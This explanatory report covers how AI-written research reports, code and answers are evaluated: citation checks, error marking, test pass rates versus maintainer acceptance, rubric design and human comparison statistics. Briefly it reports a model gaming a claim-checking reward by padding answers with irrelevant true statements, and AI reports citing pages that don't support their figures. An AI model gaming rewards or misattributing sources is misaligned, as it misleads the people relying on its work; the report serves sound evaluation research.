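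Citation accuracy also leaves out claims without citations. *ResearcherBench* (2025) therefore reports two scores. *Faithfulness* is the share of cited claims that their sources support, and *groundedness* measures how much of the text has citations. If a report makes 40 claims but cites sources for only the ten safest, it could score 100% for faithfulness with three-quarters of its claims unchecked. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) has an AI agent look up the report's factual statements whether or not they have citations.

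A claim that its source supports can still be false, because the source may be wrong, out of date or unrepresentative. A true claim can also lack a source that supports it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10% to 20% of claims in AI investment reports could not be verified from their citations. In one of its examples, a report misinformed readers by saying that the UK competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, when the government page it cited gave 3 November. In another, a report correctly gave $35 billion as the price of a company takeover, but readers had no way to confirm the figure because the cited page had apparently never existed.

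*CompareDR* (2026) separates these faults by giving each claim two verdicts, one on whether the cited source supports it and one on whether all the available evidence does. It also doesn't count a page that fails to load as evidence against the claim. Sometimes an AI has a source for a claim but cites the wrong one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) found such a case when tracing mistakes in systems where several AI agents divide up the research. An agent wrote that an investment was about 0.5% of a firm's annual fee income. The figure came from documents the agent had read, but it cited a different page that didn't contain it. An editor can fix that quickly, whereas an invented figure puts the surrounding analysis in doubt.

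Scores from different sets of tasks aren't comparable. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), citation accuracy and effective citations fell for most systems when the prompts made stricter demands for evidence. To compare two AI systems, the council should give both the same questions on the same day.

### Marking errors by type and severity

A count of unsupported claims gives a misspelt name the same weight as a dangerously wrong figure. Translators have dealt with this problem through *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), a scheme in which experts mark each error in a text and record its type and severity. Users can adapt the hierarchy of error types to their own purpose. The score is a weighted total of the errors.

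Freitag and colleagues tested the scheme on a large scale in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). Professional translators, who could see the whole document, marked errors in more than 100,000 translated segments from English to German and from Chinese to English. The researchers also collected ratings on a seven-point scale from professionals and from crowdworkers. The crowd ratings correlated poorly with the expert error marking and ranked translation systems differently. Error marking showed a clear gap between human and machine translations, which undermined claims that machines had caught up. The contrast shows that many cheap ratings can rank systems in the wrong order. It doesn't prove that marking errors is better than rating, because the crowdworkers differed from the translators in expertise as well as in method.

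MQM became the usual standard for testing automatic translation scores at WMT, a yearly machine-translation competition. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in the 2022 round, eleven professionals covered the two language pairs above, two or three of them marked each segment, and the organisers averaged their scores. In the 2021 data, agreement between pairs of raters was only 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, although that was significantly better than with other rating methods.

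The officers could adapt the scheme by giving 10 penalty points to an error that could change the vote, 5 to one that would mislead a reader on a lesser matter and 1 to a slip. If Report A's nine errors are the winter range, two lesser misleading figures and six slips, it gets 10 + 10 + 6 = 26 points. Report B has two slips, so it gets 2 points, or 12 if the officers also count the missing grid connection as an error that could change the vote.

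Omissions are easier to mark in a translation because experts can compare it with the original text. For a report, they need the agreed list of topics to mark omissions consistently. Penalty points also give no credit for merit. An excellent section on charging contracts would not improve Report A's total, while a two-line report that recommends nothing would contain no errors. The marked errors are probably more useful than the total because they show the writer what to fix.

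### Measures of use

Evaluators can also look at what happens when people use the output. The best evidence comes from software, because programs can be run. Automatic tests run a program on known inputs and compare its results with the expected ones, so the pass rate is an objective measure.

Code can pass its tests and still not be ready to use. In its *Research Update* (August 2025), METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed all the tests written by the projects' human developers 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts and judged that none could be merged into the project without more work.

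Four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. In one, the reviewers found that the main function was still wrong. They estimated that the passing attempts would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, compared with 42 minutes across all 15. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the AI's work had probably saved time even though none of it was ready. This evidence is limited because only four attempts passed, the fixing times were rough guesses, and both projects have unusually high standards.

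A larger follow-up dealt with some of these weaknesses. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written code changes from SWE-bench Verified, a popular test set of real software problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. Without this baseline, all their disagreements and changes of mind would count against the AI.

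METR found that, after adjusting for the baseline, maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. Maintainers rejected some changes over style and project standards, but others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Unlike human developers, the AI systems had no chance to respond to comments. The newest models in the study were from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

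Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 AI-written changes that projects had merged to make their software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine made no significant difference or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the change worked.

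Rejection can be just as misleading. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined 326 proposed fixes that projects had closed without merging. One of the two most common reasons was failing tests, but the other was that someone else had already fixed the problem. Whether a project accepts a change is still some evidence of its quality. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), each additional failed automatic check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging.

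Reports have no equivalent of a test suite, so officers can instead record how long they spend editing one before it goes to councillors. This weights each fault by the time it takes to fix. Correcting a date takes a minute, while researching the missing grid connection might take a day, so Report B could need more work than Report A despite having fewer errors. But errors that nobody notices add no editing time, so a careless officer's record would make Report A look almost finished.

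Time is also becoming harder to measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, some developers kept work out of METR's timing studies because they expected AI to speed that work up, which removes the tasks where AI helps most. Many developers now also run several AI agents at once, so it is hard to tell how long they spent on each task.

The share of text kept is easier to record. If 2,400 of Report A's 3,000 words survive into the final version, the share is 80%. But an officer might rewrite a sound paragraph to match the council's style, or keep a wrong range figure because it looks plausible. Text that people delete may also have helped them, as Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest. Like acceptance, the share kept reflects someone's decision, so it can be no more reliable than that person's checking.

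### When the count becomes the target

All of these measures become less informative once people train or choose systems to score well on them. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied ten systems from a public ranking for question answering, where systems also had to show the facts behind their answers. The automatic scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of quality and became less informative the more researchers used them.

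Amatya and colleagues found a clear case in claim checking. One of their five training methods rewarded a model for each supported claim but only weakly for relevance. The reward rose as the model added true statements that didn't answer the question, and 36% of its biographies contained some. The padded version of Report B would have scored well under this reward. If an AI company advertises a high factuality score, the officers should still check by hand a few claims that the vote depends on.

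## Writing a rubric and scoring with it

Counts cover only what someone can look up or measure. Whether Report A makes a sound argument for buying the buses is a matter of judgement. A rubric lets the officers break that judgement into smaller questions that different people are likely to answer the same way.

### Turning a wish into criteria

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement and an analytic rubric gives a score on each dimension, which are the two kinds of grading that educators debate. An *atomic* rubric is a list of statements that are each true or false of the report, so the rater decides whether the report does something, not how well.

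Suppose the council wants a report that is "well argued". The officers could take one past report that convinced them and one that didn't, and underline the passages that made the difference. They might find that the convincing report made a clear recommendation, backed each reason with a figure, addressed the high price of electric buses and said what would change its advice. They can then turn each of these features into a statement that a rater checks separately.

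Some of the statements will still be too vague. Two people reading the same passage could disagree about whether a report "deals convincingly with the purchase price". They are much less likely to disagree about whether it "says how many years of fuel savings would cover the extra purchase price". The officers should also check whether one statement could be true while another was false. If not, the rubric probably rewards the same thing twice.

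Criteria can also be too easy. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that coarse criteria give similarly high scores to good and excellent answers. It adds harder criteria drawn from the best answers. For example, besides checking that a program is correct, a rubric might check that it handles a particular unusual input efficiently.

The officers might settle on these five criteria:

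| Criterion | Points | True of Report A? | True of Report B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winter range is within 10% of the figure a neighbouring council recorded | +10 | No | Yes |
| The report gives the cost of the grid connection, or says the cost is unknown and who could quote for it | +8 | Yes | No |
| It compares the total cost of electric and diesel buses over 12 years | +6 | Yes | Yes |
| It names at least one fact that would change its recommendation | +4 | Yes | Yes |
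| It counts a grant the council has not won as certain income | −8 | Yes | No |

The first criterion names the figure to check against, so raters don't each have to find their own. The second gives full credit for admitting that the cost is unknown, because that is more useful to the council than a made-up number. The last describes a fault, so a report loses points if the statement is true.

### HealthBench

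HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses an atomic rubric on a large scale. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compare it with their own Chinese medical test in *ClinConsensus*. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. AI models generated most of the conversations, and each ends with a user message that the AI system being tested has to answer.

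The criteria are specific to each conversation and cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and following instructions. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points. An AI model, GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides whether it meets each criterion. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the formula:

- score = points for all the criteria met, including negative ones ÷ total of the positive points available
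- a result below 0 becomes 0

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives +10 for saying when to seek urgent care, +6 for asking the child's age, +4 for using plain language and −8 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. One reply explains when to seek urgent care and uses plain language, but it doesn't ask the child's age and it recommends aspirin. It gets 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 points out of a possible 20, or 0.30. Without the aspirin, it would get 14 out of 20, or 0.70.

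The 20 excludes the −8 because a perfect reply would never trigger it. By the same formula, Report A gets 8 + 6 + 4 − 8 = 10 points out of 28, or 0.36, and Report B gets 20 out of 28, or 0.71. Report B scores well despite omitting the grid connection, because its other points make up for the loss.

Ravichandran and colleagues, whose company makes a medical assistant, give an example in which a patient with haemophilia is bleeding and getting worse. One criterion gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, and another takes away 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant didn't mention calling for help, so it missed the first 10 points and also lost 10. It earned 7 points for recommending fluids and missed 8 for the dose of a drug. Its total was −3 out of 25, which becomes 0. Without the overlapping penalty, it would have scored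 0.28. The physicians may have wanted such a dangerous omission to lower the score that much, but a reader who saw only the +10 criterion would underestimate the omission's effect.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that physicians agreed with one another on whether a reply met a criterion 55% to 75% of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often. GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common answer.

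Borgohain and Mariathas then analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Physicians who checked the same reply against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who ticked "met" at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time.

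Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly help, because differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the other 81.8% depended on the case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, although this explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Genuine medical uncertainty did not affect the odds. The officers could therefore give their raters a page on the council's routes, budget and winter timetable, so that they don't have to guess what the report should have considered.

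Two tests from 2026 extend HealthBench, and several of its original authors worked on both. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) describes HealthBench Professional as having 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria, about two per conversation. MentalHealthBench has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages and 5,262 criteria, 39% of which are penalties.

### ResearchRubrics

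*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to research reports, which are usually much longer than HealthBench replies. It covers 101 questions, on topics from business planning to history, and its rubrics contain 2,593 criteria, an average of about 26 per question. For each question, one person wrote the question and its rubric, a second reviewed them and a third made final changes. The writers had strong science or engineering backgrounds and chose topics they knew but, unlike HealthBench's physicians, they weren't specialists in every subject they covered. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question.

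Weights run from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, and a report that fails one is considered fundamentally flawed. Lower weights are for optional extras. The score is again the points earned divided by the positive points available, but a report can earn half the points for partly meeting a criterion. In late 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Research did best, with 67.7%, followed by OpenAI's system with 66.4% and Perplexity's with 56.6%. Without half marks, Gemini's score fell to 61.5%. About half of all failures involved requirements that the question implied but didn't state, or combining information from several sources.

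Sharma and colleagues warn that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a lack of polish. Reporting the results for mandatory criteria separately shows which it is. If the officers made winter range and the grid connection mandatory, for example, they would see that each bus report fails one of them.

People and model judges agreed less when half marks were allowed. Macro F1 between them was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three possible verdicts. Some of this drop is inevitable, because a third option creates more ways to disagree. But the drop still suggests that the officers should split a criterion that raters keep marking "partly met".

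Sharma and colleagues also tested the wording of the criteria. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised yes-or-no agreement by 1 to 3 percentage points, but having an AI model rewrite the criteria to add detail lowered it by about 20. They suggest the rewriting changed the meaning or emphasis of the criteria. AI models may have become better at this since 2025, but someone who knows what the criteria are for should still check any rewording.

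### How rubrics fail

RIFT, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy, is a classification of mistakes in rubrics. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, describe how experts developed it by criticising 85 rubrics over four rounds, with an AI model proposing the first set of categories for them to revise. The current version has nine types of failure:

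| Failure | How it might appear in a bus-report rubric |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The report is clear and comprehensive", with no explanation of what counts |
| Ungrounded verification | "All figures are correct", with nothing to check them against |
| Bundled requirements | 10 points for being accurate, covering the grid connection and citing sources, with no partial credit |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about winter range |
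| Rigid criteria | The report must compare exactly three bus makers, though the council never asked for this |
| Redundant criteria | 5 points for "easy to read" and another 5 for "clear prose" |
| Hackable criteria | 5 points for at least 20 citations, whatever they support |
| Misaligned criteria | 5 points for a history of electric transport |
| Miscalibrated weights | 5 points for headings and 1 for winter range |

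Dixit and Hosseini used an earlier version of RIFT to look for these faults in HealthBench Professional. Most of their five AI checkers found that 89% of conversations lacked a criterion the user's message called for, and that 11% of criteria bundled several requirements together. These rates are uncertain because the models often disagreed. One model judged 2% of the rubrics hackable, and another judged 42% hackable. Agreement on which items were faulty was between 0.08 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An AI model can suggest problems for the officers to consider, but it can't yet certify that a rubric is sound.

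Dixit and Hosseini have firmer evidence that bundling changes scores. They split bundled criteria into separate ones, divided the points equally among them and had the same AI model grade the same replies again. Suppose a criterion awards 9 points to a report that covers "at least one of" the depot, driver training and grants. A report that covers only grants gets all 9 points before the split and 3 after it. If the criterion requires "all of" them, a report that covers two topics gets nothing until the split, which raises its score to 6.

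As expected from this arithmetic, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores in the affected conversations by 8 to 16 percentage points, and splitting "all of" criteria raised them by 19. The ranking of the six AI models stayed the same, so bundling matters more for judging whether a system is good enough than for choosing between systems. Splitting isn't always right. The officers deliberately let a report either give the cost of the grid connection or admit that it is unknown, and a good report has no reason to do both.

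Hackable criteria often give a report credit for mentioning a topic, whether or not what it says about the topic is correct. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a sign of this in the results of ExpertLongBench, a 2025 test of expert writing in nine fields. On average, AI models covered more than two-thirds of the items on the experts' checklists, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy. The best model's overall F1 was 33.4 out of 100.

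Rubric writers may come to favour such criteria because they are easier to apply. In *Autorubric* (2026), disagreement was 27.9% on criteria that required critical analysis and 21.5% on criteria that required a mention. The study sorted criteria by keywords, so the difference is only suggestive. But if the officers kept only the criteria on which raters agreed most, they might keep "mentions winter range" and drop "explains what the winter range means for the rural routes".

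*RubricEval* (2026) found that most model judges also struggled with several kinds of criteria that lacked clear-cut standards. Better wording has limits, though. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, physicians disagreed more about criteria that contained more value judgements, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

Weights are the hardest part of a rubric to defend. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians assigned points without a transparent rationale for ranking one element above another. Aich and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play a panel of five experts and judge which criteria were essential in 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks, then compared those judgments with the rubrics' weights. Of the 48 rubrics they could score, 10 tended to give more weight to criteria the panel considered less essential.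 This disagreement with an AI model doesn't show that the rubric writers were wrong.

They also calculated how much of the score an answer could keep if it failed one essential criterion and met all the others. In the worst case for each rubric, the answer kept 95% on average. Long rubrics make this likely, because with 20 equal criteria each is worth only 5% of the total. The officers can check their rubric for this problem by imagining a report that fails only on winter range. It would get 18 out of 28, or 0.64. If they wouldn't give that report to councillors, they need a minimum score for winter range.

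### Predicting the verdict from the rubric alone

A verdict should depend on the answer as well as the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well they could predict a model judge's verdicts without seeing the answers. Four small AI models replied to HealthBench conversations, and another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether each reply met each criterion. For each set of replies, the researchers trained a classifier to predict "met" or "not met" from the wording of the criterion alone. They tested it on the fifth of the data they had kept out of training.

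The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the replies. Someone who always gave the same verdict would get 0.50. Prediction was also better than chance with the ResearchRubrics criteria.

This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the replies, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most small models will probably fail a criterion that asks for an exact drug dose, and a teacher could similarly predict that most pupils will fail the last question in an exam. Bagaria and colleagues accept that difficulty could explain the link and don't claim to have shown a cause.

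They therefore also tested whether the judge's verdict changed when the reply did. For 493 criteria, an AI model wrote one reply that was meant to meet the criterion and one that was meant to violate it. The judge got both right in only 37.7% of pairs, when random guessing would give 25%. In 17.8% it got both wrong, and in the rest it gave the two replies the same verdict. Some of the replies may have been badly written, but the judge still performed poorly.

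In a second test, the researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and kept the reply the same. The judge reversed its verdict only 17% of the time for one model's replies and 32% for another's. But a reply can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, a report that doesn't mention leasing fails both "recommends leasing the buses" and "recommends against leasing the buses". Most of the unchanged verdicts were "not met" both times, so the test may make the judge look worse than it was.

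Qwen2.5-7B is also a small model from 2024, so the results may not apply to the models people would now choose as judges. The officers can run the same kind of check on their own rubric, for example by changing the winter range in a copy of Report B to a wrong figure and seeing whether the rater withdraws the 10 points. They could also look for criteria that every report passes or every report fails. Such criteria can't help the officers choose between the reports, but they may still be worth keeping as minimum standards.

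### Whether a checklist can capture the whole

Critics of checklists, such as Sadler, object that the quality of a complex work is more than a sum of separate parts. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that the usual formula assumes each criterion contributes to the total independently and in proportion to its points. That assumption fails for Report A, because its wrong winter range also undermines the cost comparison that earns it 6 points.

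Zheng and colleagues make a related complaint that average scores reward scattered pieces of a good answer. Their Chinese test has 30 equally weighted criteria per case. An answer that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit. The tenth criterion met, and each one after it, adds 1/21 of the full score. An answer that meets 12 therefore gets 3/21, or 14%, instead of the 40% it would get from a simple average.

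They chose 10 because physicians who answered 285 of the cases met an average of only 10.2 criteria, or 34%. The 11 AI models in the study met between 40% and 52%. The physicians may have left out a lot that mattered, but the models may also have gained points for details that a busy doctor would sensibly omit. The comparison is rough because other physicians graded the physicians' answers, while GPT-5.1 graded the models'.

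Supporters of checklists reply that checklists make judgements more consistent. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* reports that CheckEval, a 2025 method that replaces rating scales with yes-or-no questions, raised average agreement among twelve model judges by 0.45. In *RubricsTree* (2026), using a branching set of yes-or-no criteria for health advice instead of a company's existing broad principles raised agreement with a panel of six experts from 0.29 to 0.88 on overall scores and from 0.43 to 0.79 on individual criteria.

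Greater consistency doesn't always bring scores closer to human judgement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human scores made model judges agree more with one another but not with people. If every judge gives points for any mention of the grid connection, they can agree on the score while missing that the cost is wrong.

We can test the objection more directly by checking whether a checklist predicts the overall score that people give. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that analytic rubrics did not consistently match people's scores better than holistic rubrics did. The result depended on how complex the instructions were and how the researchers combined the separate scores.

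*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared a single overall score with CheckEval's checklist on student essays and summaries, using four AI models as judges. The checklist came closer to the human scores in six of eight comparisons, but in two of those the difference was less than 0.01. The paper's own method uses a fixed checklist, requires quotations as evidence and adjusts the result to fit 200 human scores. On the essays, its agreement with the human scores was about 0.7, while the single score and CheckEval's checklist were both below 0.5. Those two simpler methods were not fitted to human scores in this comparison, but Hong and colleagues report that the adjustment alone doesn't explain the gain.

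The two sides therefore differ partly over evidence, since agreement on the listed criteria can't show whether the list is complete. They also tend to have different kinds of work in mind. A checklist is likely to work well when people can name the requirements in advance, each has value by itself, and failing one doesn't spoil the others. Emergency medical advice often comes close to meeting these conditions, but short stories rarely do.

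A report on buses is somewhere in between, and the officers can write some of the connections into the rubric. They could give the 6 points for the cost comparison only if the winter range is right, which would lower Report A's score from 0.36 to 0.14. But a rule like this can't reward an unexpected merit, such as a warning that the bus maker is close to bankruptcy. Raters need space to record merits and faults the rubric left out, and the officers should decide before scoring how much those notes can change the result.

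## Collecting human judgements

People have to apply a rubric, and they can also judge qualities that nobody managed to write down. The officers could instead ask readers which report they prefer. Either way, the officers have to decide who judges, what the judges see and how to combine the answers, and each decision can change which report is judged better.

### Setting up the judgements

Experts, users and crowdworkers notice different things. An engineer can tell that a winter range is a third too high, which a councillor would probably miss. The councillor knows whether the report answers the council's question, and may be unable to follow a paragraph that the engineer finds clear. Crowdworkers are cheap and quick to recruit, which suits questions that need no special knowledge, but Freitag and colleagues' translation study suggests they are a poor substitute for experts on specialised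 work. The officers could therefore ask the engineer about accuracy and the councillors about clarity and usefulness.

Judges can mark each report on a *rating scale* or say which of two reports is better, which is called a *pairwise comparison*. With a rating scale, the officers can set a pass mark, and a new report needs only one reading. But one rater's 7 may be another's 5, and a rater's own standard can shift between the first report and the tenth. Pairwise comparison avoids arguments about what a 7 means, but it takes more work when there are many reports, because 20 reports make 190 pairs. It also doesn't show whether the winner is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, although a comparison among the six would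 still have produced a winner. It helps to ask judges both which report is better and whether they would send it to councillors.

Judging passages is faster than judging whole reports and shows where the faults are. Raters can judge clarity, or whether a source supports a claim, one passage at a time. But contradictions between sections and missing topics don't show up in a single passage, so raters need to read the whole report to give an overall verdict. They can then mark the passages they based it on, which gives the writer something to fix.

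A second rater is useful even for a small job, because with only one you can't tell how much the result depends on who does the rating. The number of additional raters worth paying for depends on how closely the raters agree.

Raters shouldn't know which system wrote which report, and they shouldn't see each other's verdicts before giving their own. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people play two AI-written games and vote for the better one, shows the games in random order and hides the systems' identities until it has stored the vote. Random order matters because position sometimes affects votes. Arena, a public site where people choose between answers from two anonymous AI models, began counting a new kind of comparison in May 2026. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, those votes favoured the model on the left, so the site corrected for this. Position made no detectable difference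 on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found that the model in the first position won 49.94% of the site's decisive votes. Waiting time can also affect votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for how long each answer took to load.

The last decision is how to count ties. Suppose ten councillors compare the reports, and five prefer Report B, two prefer Report A and three call it a tie. Report B's win rate is 71% if the officers drop the ties and 65% if they count each tie as half a win for each side. It "wins or ties" 80% of the time. Arena counts a tie as both a win and a loss, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) explains, and gives each half the weight of a decisive vote, which is equivalent to half a win for each side. Banning ties would reveal slight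 preferences, but it would also force councillors with no preference to choose at random.

A tie can also mean that both outputs are good or both are useless. Of the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". The share of "both are bad" votes rose over time. The study tested whether changes in the prompts, models and website explained the rise, and it attributes the remainder to voters' rising standards. If the officers recorded "both are bad" as a tie, they would lose the warning that neither report was fit to use.

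### GDPval

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, is an example of careful human comparison of long outputs. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to turn their own work into tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response. Deliverables include spreadsheets, slides, design files and audio. One task, shown on a conference poster about *GDPval*, is to produce an illustrated guide to handling reservations at a private golf club in Hawaii. The full test has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI released 220 of them openly.

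For those 220 tasks, other people in the same occupation read the request and files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Seven AI systems each attempted every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's work. That makes nine comparisons per task for each system, or 1,980 across all 220 tasks.

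Using three attempts and three graders is sensible because it shows how much a system's work varies and how much people differ in judging it. But the AI's work was compared with only one professional's deliverable, so a win might mean that the AI's work was excellent or that this professional did worse work than usual.

A loss can also mean different things. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how serious its failures were. The experts most often said the work was acceptable but weaker than the human version. They called it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings, and catastrophic in roughly 3%. In another 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and considered GPT-5's work better.

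The graders weren't told which system had produced a deliverable, but they could sometimes have guessed. The researchers removed system names from the filenames but didn't change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Rewriting everything in one house style would have hidden these clues, but it would also have changed the work. An easier precaution is to ask graders afterwards to guess which system produced each piece. If they guess better than chance, the evaluators can check whether those who guessed correctly voted differently from the rest.

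Graders preferred Claude Opus 4.1 overall, and it stood out for layout, while GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 led on plain text, and Claude led on every other type of file. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that neat layout won votes even when the content was no better. This is plausible, but the text tasks also came from different occupations than the other tasks, and a presentable slide deck is part of what a client pays for. Formatting clearly had some influence, since a long prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work, mostly for layout problems, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Someone who cares mainly about correct figures should therefore ask graders about accuracy separately.

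The 2025 scores are out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports that GPT‑5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reports results on a version of the test by the company Artificial Analysis. "Wins or ties" is a generous measure, since a system that won 40% of comparisons, tied 12% and lost 48% would score 52% despite losing more often than it won.

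### What 71% agreement means

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a number: 1 for preferring the AI's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their numbers, so opposite preferences count as 0 and a preference paired with a tie counts as 0.5. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%.

This sounds fairly high, but two graders who tossed coins would reach 50%. Statisticians often correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*:

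- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement at 50%, GDPval's figure becomes (0.708 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.42.

The true value is probably lower, because chance agreement rises when one verdict is more common. GPT-4o's work beat the human's only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked its work at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found higher agreement for weaker systems and attributed this to those systems' work being easier to tell from a professional's, but chance agreement may explain some of the difference.

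Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort things into categories. *Fleiss' kappa* does the same for larger groups, and *Krippendorff's alpha* also allows missing ratings and ordered or numerical scales. For marks such as 80 out of 100, researchers often use an *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less suitable because the verdicts in their study have an order, with a tie in the middle. But alpha and the weighted form of kappa both handle ordered verdicts, so they could have reported a figure corrected for chance, which would have been more informative.

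Kappa can mislead too. Suppose two officers each pass 95 of 100 reports and agree on 92 of them. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. Each officer fails five reports, but they agree on only one of those failures. It is best to give the plain percentage agreement as well as kappa, and to say how common each verdict was.

The same correction changes the comparison with GDPval's automated grader, an AI model that OpenAI set up to imitate the experts. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Coin tosses would give 50%, so the grader beat chance by 15.7 points and the experts by 20.8, which makes the grader's margin about three-quarters of theirs. The comparison leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often couldn't grade them or was less likely to grade them reliably. The grader also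 agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models. OpenAI still recommends using human experts for grading.

### Turning comparisons into a scale

When there are more than two systems, the officers need a way to combine the comparisons. Most public rankings use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each system a single rating and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines how often one beats the other. On the scale used for Elo ratings in chess, the rule is:

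- chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the average can be set to 1,000 or any other number. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favour of the higher-rated side.

Suppose system A wins 60% of its comparisons with system B. Its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of about 70 points. If B also beats a third system, C, 60% of the time, A should be about 140 points above C. The odds multiply to 2.25 to 1, so the model predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Raters have much less to read because they don't have to compare every pair of systems. The scores also account for the strength of the opponents, so a system that wins 60% of the time against good systems scores higher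 than one that does so against poor ones.

Ratings can look more exact than they are. If A won 60 of 100 independent votes, its true win rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and the rating gap anywhere from zero to about 145 points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found that removing a few votes could change the order at the top of even large sites' rankings.

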